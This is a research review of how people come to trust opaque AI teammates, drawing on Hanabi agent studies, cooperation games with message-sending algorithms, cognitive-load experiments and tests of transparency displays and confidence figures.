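Siu and colleagues paired 29 adults with an Other-Play agent and with SmartBot, the best-scoring rule-based agent at the time. Each person played three games with one agent and then three with the other, without knowing which was which. One aim was to test whether Other-Play's training for unfamiliar partners would make it a better teammate for people. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but participants clearly favoured SmartBot when they compared the two at the end. They trusted it more, understood it better, found it more reliable and felt that it understood them better.

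Three participants who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play still chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play but only 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

If both agents deserved the same trust, participants must have trusted at least one of them too much or too little. The scores don't show whether the agents deserved equal trust, because they varied widely between people, the researchers did not control which cards came up, and a team's score depends on the person as well as the agent. A partner that is easy to understand may also be the safer choice in a new situation.

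The difference in trust appeared only in the final comparison. Participants also rated the statement "I do not trust the agent" after each game, and neither the type of agent nor the player's experience had a significant effect on these ratings. With 29 people, a direct comparison may reveal a preference that separate ratings are too noisy to show.

The ratings after each game could still have shown whether trust was growing. The statistical model included the set of games (first or second) and the game's number within the set. Siu and colleagues say these factors were sometimes significant, but they do not report how they affected any rating. They refer to the supplement only for participants' backgrounds and scores. Trust in Other-Play may therefore have risen, fallen or stayed flat over the three games, and even a full set of ratings would include only three per person.

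Scores were significantly higher in the second set of games than in the first, and the rise within a set was nearly significant (p = 0.061). Each person changed partners between sets, so the improvement between sets probably came from getting better at Hanabi in general. The smaller rise within a set could partly reflect people getting used to their partner.

### Why experienced players objected more

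Most of the dislike of Other-Play came from people who knew the game well. Siu and colleagues classed the 19 participants who rated their experience above 5 out of 7 as experts and the other ten as novices. The two groups rated SmartBot similarly. Experts rated Other-Play lower than novices did on teamwork, on how comfortable they felt with it and on how well the team was playing. They also felt that they and Other-Play understood each other's intentions less. All of these differences were more than one standard deviation, except the one for how well the team was playing.

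The researchers suggest that experts make decisions by recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner prevents them from doing. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, an expert starts with a shortlist of conventions that could explain a hint. If the agent's convention is not on that list, she may confidently misread its hints. A novice who takes the same hints literally has less to unlearn, so the strategy would mislead the expert more.

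Alternatively, experts may have been better at noticing Other-Play's mistakes, in which case their low ratings would reflect how it played and not its opacity. Siu and colleagues also point out that experience was associated with higher scores only when people played with SmartBot, but this is weak support for either explanation. The correlation was 0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with Other-Play, and although only the first was statistically significant, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

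### Learned agents that people liked

Siu, Peña and colleagues (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025) tested a wider range of agents with 241 people. This time, people rated some learned agents among the highest, above the rule-based ones. Researchers had trained these learned agents with *off-belief learning*, which controls how much meaning an agent reads into its partner's moves.

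Fukushima and colleagues explain the method as a series of levels. At the first level, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. The agent then learns almost nothing from a hint that a card is red except that the card is red, which leaves little room for a private code. At the second level, the agent interprets past moves as if a first-level player had made them. If first-level players tend to point out cards that their partner can use, a second-level player can take a hint about a card as a sign that the card is useful. Each further level builds on the one before. The resulting conventions follow reasoning that a person could probably work out, unlike a rule that any colour hint means "discard your fifth card".

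The higher levels still depend heavily on unspoken meaning. The gap between predicted and actual failures, which was 26 percentage points for human pairs, grew from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth. If the highly rated agents in the 2025 experiment included these higher levels, people can evidently get on with a learned partner that uses conventions almost as much as they do.

People's ratings of the agents in 2025 were only weakly correlated with team score (0.35), which accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. When the researchers left out a bot that played at random, the correlation fell to 0.20, or 4% of the variation. Ratings tended to be lower for agents that made *dominated* moves, such as needlessly throwing away a playable card or losing a life.

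Like Other-Play, off-belief agents learned their strategies and did not explain them, but people did not rate them poorly. Neither trait therefore seems enough to explain the distrust of Other-Play. Dominated moves are a more likely cause, because a player can see that they are wrong without knowing the agent's strategy. If so, lower trust is a reasonable response to those moves, even if the final score is good.

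Moves that only look wrong are harder to judge. When an agent answers a colour hint by discarding its fifth card, a person may see a blunder even though the discard is a sensible reply under the agent's own conventions. The person's low rating would then come from opacity after all. To separate the effects of opacity and real blunders, researchers could pair people with one agent that uses an arbitrary code but never makes a dominated move, and with another that uses familiar conventions but sometimes blunders. The 2025 experiment collected ratings only once for each block of four games, so it cannot show whether people forgave either kind of move with practice.

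### The partner an agent trained with

A learned agent fared much worse in a study of two new questionnaires about teamwork. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers and a learned agent called Rainbow. Participants found out whether a partner was human after playing with it but before rating it. The questionnaires do not measure trust directly, although one includes an item on predictability.

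| Average rating, from 1 to 6 | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner's cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Predictability (one item on the cooperativity scale) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Teaming, overall | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Sense of being a team (part of teaming) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Participant's own contribution (part of teaming) | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

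Players found the rule-based agent as predictable as another person, and the learned agent far less predictable. They rated their own contribution about the same whichever partner they had, which suggests that they blamed the partner for poor teamwork. The overall teaming score includes these self-ratings, so the learned agent looks better on it than on the questions about the team alone.

Rainbow had learned by playing with Piers rather than with copies of itself. *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) found that most Rainbow agents trained with rule-based partners learned to play well only with those partners, although one training partner led to a much more general strategy. The agent in Attig and colleagues' 2026 study may therefore have been a weaker teammate for people as well as harder to read. Attig and colleagues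 leave the comparison of ratings with performance to later work, so their result cannot separate the effect of weaker play from the effect of being harder to read.

Hand-written agents can also be hard to read. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,035 older games in which people played with one of three rule-based agents. Two of the agents chose their hints by reasoning about what they wanted the person to do. The third, called Outer, gave informative hints but did not reason about intent. The cards people chose to play had a 38% to 41% chance of failing with each agent, based on literal information alone. People's plays actually failed 34.4% of the time with Outer, but as little as 14.4% of the time with one of the other two.

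One explanation is that players read nonexistent intentions into Outer's hints. They took similar risks with a partner whose hints deserved less weight, which would be a form of over-reliance. Two participants made more than half of all the plays, but the contrast with Outer also held when the researchers compared plays by the same person. The median participant played only two games, too few to show whether people would eventually have become more cautious.

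Players may also care about whether the agent understands them. In the 2021 experiment, participants thought SmartBot understood them better than Other-Play did. In *Emergence of Cooperative Impression*, Osawa, Kawagoe and colleagues (2021) studied agents that inferred their own hidden cards from the human player's actions. The more accurately an agent did this, the more likely people were to see it as intelligent, likeable and good at communicating. An agent that seems to ignore a player's hints could therefore lose the player's trust, even if the player understood the agent's hints perfectly.

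### Messages about plans

Hanabi players cannot ask a partner what a move meant. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, tested a learning algorithm called S++ in games where players could sometimes announce their plans. In each round of these games, two players with partly conflicting interests choose between cooperating and looking after themselves. S++ has a set of simple strategies and switches between them based on how well it has been doing.

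In a first experiment without messages, people played four such games for at least 50 rounds each. People and S++ cooperated with each other in fewer than 30% of rounds. This may reflect a stall in trust, though people also failed to cooperate consistently with one another. Apart from opacity, people would also have had good reason to be cautious if S++ first tried to bully them. It did this in an illustration where it played a copy of itself at Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way, and it became cooperative only when bullying failed.

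The researchers then created S#, a version of S++ that can exchange messages from a fixed list with its partner at the start of each round. Its messages described the strategy it was following, and it considered its partner's proposals when choosing a strategy. In the final experiment, 66 people played three games with each other and with S#. The researchers hid each partner's identity, so prejudice against known bots could not have lowered cooperation.

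| Pair | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | Infrequent | About twice as frequent |
| A person and the algorithm | Infrequent | About twice as frequent |
| Two copies of the algorithm | About as frequent as in the pairs above with messages | More consistent than in any other pair |

Messages also helped people and S# settle into cooperation sooner, so they affected how quickly cooperation grew as well as its overall level. But they helped pairs of people just as much, so the benefit may have come from easier coordination in general rather than from removing an opacity specific to learned agents.

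Exchanging messages also changed what S# did, because it could respond to its partner's proposals. An earlier version ignored replies, but it still earned substantially more with people in a block-sharing game when it could send messages. Announcing a plan can therefore help even if the algorithm ignores what its partner says. However, S# also used its messages to persuade, and it sent more threats and hostile remarks than people did, so the result does not show that adding an explanation of its strategy would have worked as well.

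Crandall and colleagues measured cooperation, not trust. A player may cooperate without trusting her partner, because cooperating earns her more or because she fears retaliation. After the games with messages, participants rated how clear their partner's intentions were, and the ratings of S# and of human partners did not differ significantly. That comparison covers only games with messages, so it does not show how much the messages clarified the algorithm's intentions.

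S#'s messages were a fairly reliable guide to what it would do next. Crandall and colleagues found that S# usually carried out the plans it proposed and rarely abandoned cooperation once both sides had settled into it, whereas many people broke their word. No version of S# announced one plan and followed another, so it is unclear whether players believed the messages because S# had followed through on earlier ones or would have believed them anyway.

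## How much mental effort does an opaque agent demand?

A Hanabi player has to work out what her partner's hints mean while planning her own moves. A user who can't spare that effort may never learn an agent's strategy, however long they work together. Mental effort could therefore explain how opacity limits trust, but the evidence for this is limited. In the experiment that tested the idea most directly, people trusted an agent less when it gave no explanations, but there was no clear sign that they found the task more demanding.

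Most of these studies measure *mental workload*, the mental effort a task demands, with the NASA Task Load Index. This questionnaire asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Some researchers add up all six ratings, while others use only the mental demand rating.

### What working out a strategy involves

To infer an agent's strategy, a user has to watch the agent while doing her own task, remember what it did, compare the rules that could explain it, and revise her ideas when it surprises her. This takes attention and working memory, the small store that holds information while people use it.

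In the grid-search task, participants steered their own spotlight while the automated searcher crossed the grid, so they could easily miss some of its moves. Missing moves delays learning but does not prevent it. In the earlier example, where each move was only 1.1 times as probable from a skilled searcher as from a random one, an observer needed 49 moves to be 99% sure of the searcher's skill. If she saw only one move in four, the searcher would have to make 196 moves for her to be as sure. People may also watch less closely when an agent works well. *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018) reports that people monitored automation less well when it was 90% reliable than when it was 50% reliable. Users may therefore have fewer chances to learn an agent's strategy when it has a good record.

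A user can keep a running impression of the agent's skill without remembering individual moves, but she needs to remember them to check a new rule that might explain what the agent has already done. If she remembers only the last five moves, and each favours the new rule by a factor of 1.1, she can be only 62% sure of it. If she starts again like this with every new rule, her confidence could stay near that level indefinitely, and her trust might stall too. Researchers could test this by giving some users a log of the agent's past moves. If memory is the obstacle, those users' trust should grow faster.

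Comparing rules gets harder as the number of possible rules grows. Workers in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game had this difficulty when objects had more visible features.

Distraction seems to interfere less with memory for surprises. Mieth, Bell and Buchner (2016), in *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations*, had people play a money game with 40 partners, each shown as a photograph. Half the partners looked trustworthy and half did not, and half of each group cheated. In two of the three experiments, participants also had to classify piano tones. With or without the tones, their memory was better for which trustworthy-looking partners had cheated than for which had cooperated. A separate test confirmed that the tone task disrupted memory for digits and locations. Busy people can therefore still remember that a partner defied their expectations. But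 remembering that someone cheated is simpler than working out why a searcher turned left. A busy user might remember that the agent did something odd but not the details she would need to correct her theory.

### Less trust, but no clear rise in demand

*Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) studied 38 students in 19 teams, each with two people and an automated agent. The teams placed crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver and earned a bonus based on how many crimes they caught. The two people saw records of different kinds of crime, so they had to share what they knew over a video call. In each of eight six-minute rounds, the agent placed 12 pins, which participants could move but not delete.

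In some rounds the agent gave a reason for each placement and showed whether its certainty was high or medium. In others it announced each placement without a reason and listed its certainty as "unknown". The researchers also varied the agent's reliability, with high certainty for nine of the 12 pins in the more reliable version and three in the less reliable one.

Eloy and colleagues expected people without explanations to hold each recommendation in "suspended judgement", neither trusting nor distrusting it, and to need more time and effort to decide. Participants rated their trust and mental demand after every round.

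| Measure | Change without explanations | Change with lower reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the agent | −0.30 (p < 0.001) | −0.31 (p < 0.001) |
| Mental demand (0–20) | +0.30 (p = 0.128) | +0.37 (p = 0.058) |
| Seconds before moving one of the agent's pins | −3.7 (p = 0.543) | +13.9 (p = 0.024) |
| Agent's pins left in place, out of 12 | −0.34 (p = 0.092) | −0.32 (p = 0.120) |
| Perceived performance (0–20) | −0.33 (p = 0.367) | −1.07 (p = 0.005) |

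Removing the explanations lowered trust about as much as lowering reliability did, but it did not significantly change mental demand or response time. Lower reliability made people slower to move the agent's pins. Response times covered only the pins that people moved, so they exclude time spent considering pins that people left alone.

Eloy and colleagues conclude that explanations did not affect mental demand, whereas low reliability tended to raise it. But the two estimates are almost the same size, so the data don't show that an unreliable agent is more demanding than an unexplained one. Given the published standard error of 0.20, removing explanations probably changes reported demand by between −0.1 and +0.7 points on the 20-point scale, so a large rise is unlikely, at least in this task.

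A small overall change in mental effort could be the result of two larger changes that roughly cancel out. Explanations take effort to read, but without them people have to judge the advice unaided. Reading them can even take more effort than it saves. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, found that transparent displays raised pilots' workload.

The brain recordings gave some support to the original prediction. The team used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which tracks blood oxygen near the surface of the brain with infrared light. They had usable data from 35 people. In rounds without explanations, parts of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with mental workload, were more active. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in judging other people's intentions, was less active, perhaps because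 the agent had given participants less to judge.

People may have worked harder without noticing, but the recordings can't show whether they did. The dorsolateral region also responds to suspicion and helps regulate negative emotion, so its activity could reflect distrust itself. The analysis covered 42 measurement channels, and about two would pass p < 0.05 by chance. When rounds with and without explanations were compared, four channels passed on one measure of blood oxygen and five on the other. One dorsolateral channel passed on both, which makes that result more credible than the rest. Only one channel passed in the comparison for lower reliability.

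This experiment concerns the level of trust more than its growth. Average trust barely changed between rounds (−0.01 per round, p = 0.682), and the researchers did not test whether it changed at a different rate when the agent explained itself. They also removed the agent's reasons and certainty ratings together, so participants may have trusted the silent agent less because they didn't know how sure it was rather than because they couldn't follow its strategy. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) reports a similar pattern with a robot. A decision tree showing the robot's policy raised trust, but workload ratings did not differ significantly.

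### Adding load from outside

Samson and Kostyszyn (2015), in *Effects of Cognitive Load on Trusting Behavior*, tested how mental load affects trust by having 90 students play ten rounds of an investment game. In each round, a student had 10 units of money and could send any part of it to a partner, who received triple the amount sent. The partner was a program presented as a person. It returned about half of everything it held in every round except the fourth, when it returned nothing. One group played while remembering a string of seven characters, another while listening to disturbing noise, and a third without distraction.

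Students without a distraction sent an average of 6.92 units, compared with 4.87 for those remembering the string and 5.23 for those hearing the noise. In nine of the ten rounds, each unit sent brought back about 1.5, so students would have earned the most by sending everything. The distractions therefore made students' trust less accurate as well as lower.

Load did not measurably slow the growth of trust. In all three groups, trust rose, dropped after the betrayal and then recovered. This pattern did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.72), but with 30 people in each, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

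Load did change what students reacted to. The partner's last move predicted the next amount sent more strongly among distracted students, while undistracted students stuck more closely to their own earlier average. If users of an opaque agent behave the same way, their trust might rise and fall with each success or failure instead of staying flat. Mieth and colleagues caution that research on load and cooperation has produced conflicting results and several failed replications.

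Experiments with automation have not shown a consistent direction either. In *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* (Sato, Islam and colleagues, 2022), students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while managing fuel tanks and watching four gauges. An alarm that was right 70% of the time helped them with the gauges. When the target drifted more often, total workload rose from 66 to 77 on a 6-to-126 scale, and the share of time spent looking at the gauges fell from 13% to 11%.

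Trust in the alarm's performance then fell from 45.5 to 40.4, on a scale from 5 to 60, among students who were allowed to let their tracking slip. The alarm was equally reliable throughout, so it had not become less trustworthy. Students also gave lower ratings to statements such as "I understand how the automated aid will help me perform well". Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that busy users find an agent harder to understand.

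Sato and colleagues suggest that students trusted the alarm less because they saw less of what it did. But a second group, told to put tracking first, looked at the gauges even less, and their trust in the alarm's performance stayed at 42.8 whether tracking was easy or hard. Scores on the Jian questionnaire gave no clear evidence of an effect in either group.

In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (Sato, Yamani and colleagues, 2019), students with nothing at stake trusted the alarm's performance less when the tracking task was harder (42.8 compared with 46.3). Those who expected a longer session if they did badly trusted it more when the task was harder (48.5 compared with 45.2). The harder task barely raised workload ratings, so mental effort may not explain these differences. In a later study,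 *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking* (Sato, Jackson and Yamani, 2024), the number of interruptions affected how fast people responded but not how much they trusted the automation.

*Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports that people stacking a pyramid with a robot's help trusted it more in the most demanding tasks than in the least demanding ones. Within the demanding tasks, however, trust was highest when people were under relatively little cognitive load. People may value help more when a task is hard but trust the helper less when they struggle with the task.

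Unthinking reliance is a separate risk, because people can miss an agent's mistakes without trusting it any more than before. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They were worse at spotting failures when their workload was high. They also divided their attention about equally between the displays, although the least reliable one failed six times as often as the most reliable. A busy user may therefore keep relying on an agent without learning when it goes wrong.

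Some people hand over work because they don't want to do it. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (2022) describes a participant who admitted to being "too eager" to leave a tedious timing task to a machine partner, apparently before trusting it. The researchers could not tell whether trust leads people to offload mental work or whether wanting to offload it leads them to trust too soon.

### Low workload can mean giving up

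People who report little mental effort when working with an opaque agent may have understood it easily or stopped trying to. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, Siu and colleagues asked players which agent had caused them more mental workload. Players were split on this question, though they preferred the rule-based SmartBot on every other comparison.

The players' comments suggest that those who reported low workload with the learned agent, Other-Play, often did so because they had become frustrated and given up on working with it. One complained that the agent threw away cards after getting information about them, then said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is". This player may have stopped trying to work out what the agent's moves meant, which would lower mental effort without improving understanding.

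The total score on the NASA questionnaire can also hide that a player has stopped trying to read her partner. If her ratings for mental demand and effort each fall by 4 points when she gives up, but her frustration rises by 8, her total stays the same. Siu and colleagues collected the full questionnaire after each set of games but left out the results for lack of space, so the separate frustration ratings are not available.

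Asking people to predict the agent's next move would help separate the two cases. Someone who finds the agent easy to understand should predict well with little effort, while someone who has given up should do little better than chance. Eye tracking could also show whether a user still looks at the agent. Repeating these measures during a session would show when people stop trying, and whether their trust levels off before or after that point.

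### Is effort a cause or a companion?

In the missile game of Daronnat and colleagues, people had a higher workload and trusted a good agent less when its misses were unpredictable than when they were predictable. But they also spent twice as long aiming by hand with the unpredictable agent, so they may have found the game harder because they did more of the work themselves. Low trust may have come first and led them to take over the aiming.

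*Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) reviews earlier studies and finds support for the idea that trust and cognitive load affect each other. High load can lower trust, and low trust can raise load because people keep weighing up whether to work with the machine. *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024) finds no significant evidence that the link between load and trust depended on how much control a remotely operated robot had. It suggests that the robot's autonomy may affect load and trust independently.

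Mental effort has not been shown to make trust stall. Samson and Kostyszyn's experiment is the best evidence that mental load can lower trust, because they randomly assigned people to the distractions. But the load came from noise and memorised characters, not from a partner whose strategy was hard to work out, and trust still grew. Eloy and colleagues did vary what people knew about an agent, and trust fell without a measurable rise in reported demand. People may dislike relying on an agent that gives no reasons, even when doing so takes little extra effort.

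## Does transparency restore the growth of trust, or make trust more accurate?

If trust grows slowly because users cannot work out an agent's strategy, revealing the strategy should make trust grow faster. In one small experiment, trust rose from task to task when a display showed the reasoning behind each recommendation, and stayed flat when the display left the reasoning out. Most other studies of transparency measured trust only at the end or averaged it over a session. These studies suggest that explanations often raise trust and help people accept good advice, but seldom help them reject bad advice.

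### Four things an agent can disclose

Designers can describe an agent's general strategy before people use it, give a reason for each action, state how confident the agent is, or show what it plans to do next. UPS could tell drivers during training that ORION minimises the cost of the whole day. It could also explain that one house can wait because the van will pass it again at three o'clock, or estimate how likely the route is to beat the driver's usual one. Drivers already receive the plan as a list of stops.

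Each kind of information helps with a different problem. A description of the strategy can show users a rule they had not considered, so that moves that seemed odd begin to make sense. A reason for one action does this only if the user can generalise from it. A confidence figure does not reveal the strategy but may help users tell safe cases from risky ones. A plan lets users check whether the agent does what it announced, as players could with the messages in Crandall and colleagues' games.

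Experiments often combine several kinds of transparency. Many follow a model with three levels, which Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, summarise as the agent's goals and proposed actions, its reasoning, and the outcomes it expects, with their uncertainty. The labels also vary between experiments. "High" transparency in theirs meant showing how the agent calculated its scores, while Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, use "medium" for reasoning and "high" for confidence. A finding about "high transparency" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what users saw.

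### Trust over repeated use

Luo, Du and Yang, in *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust*, built a game in which a player searches a four-by-four grid for a gold bar worth 500 points. Each newly uncovered square costs 10 points, a pit costs 100, and a monster called the wumpus costs 1,000 and ends the game. Sensors detect a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the wumpus. An automated assistant uses these clues to work out what each reachable square might contain, then recommends the one with the highest expected score. If a square could equally well hold a pit, the gold or nothing, its expected score is:

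(−100 + 500 + 0) / 3 ≈ 133

If it could hold the wumpus, the gold or nothing, the expected score is about −167.

Twenty-eight people each played five maps on which they saw only a red star marking the recommended square. On another five, they also saw a display listing every reachable square, with the chance of each outcome and the expected score. The same assistant gave the advice in both conditions, which makes them easier to compare. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 9 after each map.

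Trust rose significantly over the five maps with the display, ending at about 8, but did not change significantly without it, ending at about 6.8. The difference in growth was also significant (p = 0.018), so this result is stronger evidence of a stall than the robot-route experiment of Zahedi and colleagues.

The display also seems to have made trust more accurate. Playing alone, the assistant averaged 91% of the best possible score. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the final trust ratings were about 87 with the display and 72 without it. The assistant performed well enough to justify the higher trust, although a share of the best score is not quite a success rate.

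Luo and colleagues suggest that participants without the display may have struggled to work out the assistant's strategy, "leading to stagnant trust over time". The results fit this explanation, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results and did not test whether participants could predict or explain the recommendations.

Besides revealing the assistant's strategy, the display also showed how risky each move was and let players check the assistant's reasoning, so trust may have grown because the advice was easier to verify. Without the display, some recommendations may have looked arbitrary because the assistant chose at random when several squares tied for the highest expected score, and players could not see the tie.

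Five ratings per condition are too few to distinguish a stall in trust from a slow rise. Reliance was only slightly lower without the display, and participants accepted nearly all the recommendations throughout. The paper reports no effect on game scores, but the statistics it gives for that result are the same as those for acceptance, so its evidence on performance is unclear.

An earlier experiment, by Yang and colleagues in 2017, gave a different result. People looked for threats with the help of an automated detector. Half received a plain alert, and half also saw the detector's level of confidence. Luo and colleagues report that trust rose in both groups. They suggest that the threat-detection task was simple enough for people to manage without the extra information, whereas the treasure hunt required difficult inferences. If so, opacity may limit the growth of trust only when a task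 is too complicated for users to work out the reasoning themselves.

The confidence information may still have helped after mistakes. Yang and colleagues noted that greater transparency might reduce the "cry wolf" effect, in which people start to reject a system after repeated false alarms. A false alarm is less surprising if it came with low confidence. In Guo and Yang's model of trust, this would mean a smaller failure weight. With the illustrative weights used earlier, halving the failure weight would raise the plateau from 82 to 90 for an agent that is right 90% of the time.

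In a smaller study, *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) recorded what 15 people said as their trust changed while they labelled interview passages with help from a program that learned from their corrections. Some saw which words had led to each label and others did not. The paper plots two people from each group, chosen for having the most revealing comments. With explanations, trust rose and then fell back to where it began as the users came to doubt the program's accuracy. Without explanations, trust declined. One user thought there was probably a pattern but said, "I haven't properly picked it up".

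In these comments, people linked their low trust to a strategy they could not work out. The ratings in the treasure hunt could not show this connection. The comments are still weak evidence about people in general. Overall trust did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the groups, and the program's behaviour changed as it learned, so users may not have seen equally good results.

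### How much explanations raise trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. This is consistent with the drop in trust that Eloy and colleagues found when they removed an agent's reasons and certainty ratings. But the correlation is with the level of trust, so it doesn't show whether explainability helps trust grow or makes it more accurate.

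Transparency may raise trust partly by making people feel that they understand the agent. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked at charts of how an AI had reached its decisions, with or without a written explanation from a language model. The explanations had a total effect of 0.255 on trust ratings, and a statistical analysis attributed 0.239 of this to changes in how well people thought they understood the decisions. Because the analysis relates one self-rating to another, it cannot show whether participants understood the AI any better, or whether greater understanding caused their greater trust.

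Trust questionnaires can also measure more than trust in the agent. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of a system that searches for good settings to try next. Explanations as rules, pictures or ordinary language each raised the total score on a trust questionnaire. For rules, the total rose from 56.4 to 59.9. That total includes familiarity with the system, which rose from 2.0 to 2.4 out of 5. Trust itself rose from 2.8 to 3.2, but the average score for understanding and predictability stayed at 3.2.

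### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Explanations can improve people's decisions without making people follow an agent much more often. Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, analysed data from 140 people who searched buildings in a simulated town with a robot scout. The robot reported whether each building was safe, and participants chose whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting on the gear took time, but participants who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation and had to restart.

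One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen. Each version gave its decision alone, with a confidence figure, or with its sensor readings.

| Robot | Information given | Trust (1–7) | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty camera | Decision only | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% |
| Faulty camera | Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% |
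| Faulty camera | Sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% |
| Always right | Decision only | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Always right | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Always right | Sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% |

The faulty robot was wrong about 17% of the time, so someone who always followed it would have been right about 83% of the time. People who heard only its decisions did worse than that, presumably because they overrode good advice as well as bad. Those who also saw its confidence did better. When the camera missed a gunman, other sensors could still pick up signs of danger, and the conflict lowered the robot's stated confidence. A user could learn to put on gear whenever that confidence was low.

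Explanations made no significant difference to trust in the robot that was always right. Trust in it was already close to the top of the scale without them, so a lack of explanations does not always limit trust. But this robot's task was easy to understand, and participants soon found out whether it had been right. The paper averages trust over three missions and does not show how trust grew.

In a study by Gegoff and colleagues, 193 people each chose between two uncrewed vehicles on 120 missions. An automated adviser compared the vehicles on speed, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Everyone saw its final scores, and one group also saw how it had adjusted them for conditions such as storms. The adviser was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Participants counted as correctly accepting its advice only if they also judged correctly whether its information was accurate.

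People who saw the calculations accepted good advice 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those who saw only the scores. The benefit was greatest with the less reliable adviser, whose good advice people otherwise tended to reject or misjudge. But seeing the calculations did not help people catch bad advice. With the more reliable adviser, they rejected 65% of wrong recommendations when they saw the calculations and 67% when they did not. Trust ratings at the end did not differ between the two groups. Both groups saw some of the adviser's reasoning, so the experiment did not test a fully opaque adviser.

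*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same research group, pooled six experiments with this kind of task. Greater transparency raised trust and helped people tell good advice from bad overall. People got better at telling them apart because they accepted more good advice, not because they rejected more bad advice. They also became more inclined to agree with the adviser whatever it recommended.

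Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose an adviser is right on 80 of 100 missions. If transparency raises acceptance of good advice from 88% to 92%, people make about three more correct choices. Rejection of bad advice would have to fall by 16 percentage points to cancel that gain, because only 20 missions involve bad advice. If one wrong choice can destroy a vehicle, a much smaller fall could outweigh the benefit.

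Trust can also rise without any clear change in decisions. Patton and colleagues analysed data from 126 people who tried to identify a hostile ship among six. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship or shadowed its movements. After a few moves, an automated aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. Half the participants also saw a reason, such as the ship having shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves.

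Average trust was 5.49 out of 7 with the reason and 5.03 without it. But people followed the aid about equally often, on 88% of trials with the reason and 86% without it. When the aid was wrong, they followed it on 74% of trials with the reason and 68% without it. Neither this difference nor the difference in accuracy was statistically significant. The aid was right 87% of the time, so somewhat higher trust may have been justified, but the reason did not help people recognise the aid's errors.

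### Time and mental effort

In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the adviser's calculations took an average of 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision, while those who saw only its scores took 18.0. They also rated their workload lower, at 53.0 out of 100 rather than 57.6. Tatasciore and colleagues found the same pattern across their pooled experiments. More information can save effort when it replaces a calculation that users would otherwise do themselves.

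The form of the information probably matters. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the reduction in mental effort partly to their use of icons and graphs, since other studies had mostly used text. Seeing the calculations made the task easier but did not raise trust, so reducing effort is evidently not enough on its own, at least when users already see some of the reasoning.

### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is useful only if it separates good advice from bad clearly enough to affect a decision. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested this with 56 students who steered a ship to avoid collisions. An automated aid recommended which way to turn. Half the students also saw its confidence, which was lower in harder situations.

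| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Advice that was correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 75–80% | 100% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 59% |

The figures did not significantly change trust, how often students followed the aid, or how safely they steered. When the aid was wrong, students followed it 61% of the time with the figures and 51% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

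This may be partly because the figures fell by only about 10 points between easy and difficult situations, while accuracy fell by about 40. Students who believed the figures would have been too cautious about easy cases and not cautious enough about difficult ones. Even a perfectly accurate figure might not change a decision if users had no better way to choose.

The type of figure also matters. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Du, Huang and Yang in which 60 people used a threat detector. People relied on it more appropriately when they knew how likely it was to be right, either overall or on a particular alert, than when they knew what share of threats and non-threats it identified correctly.

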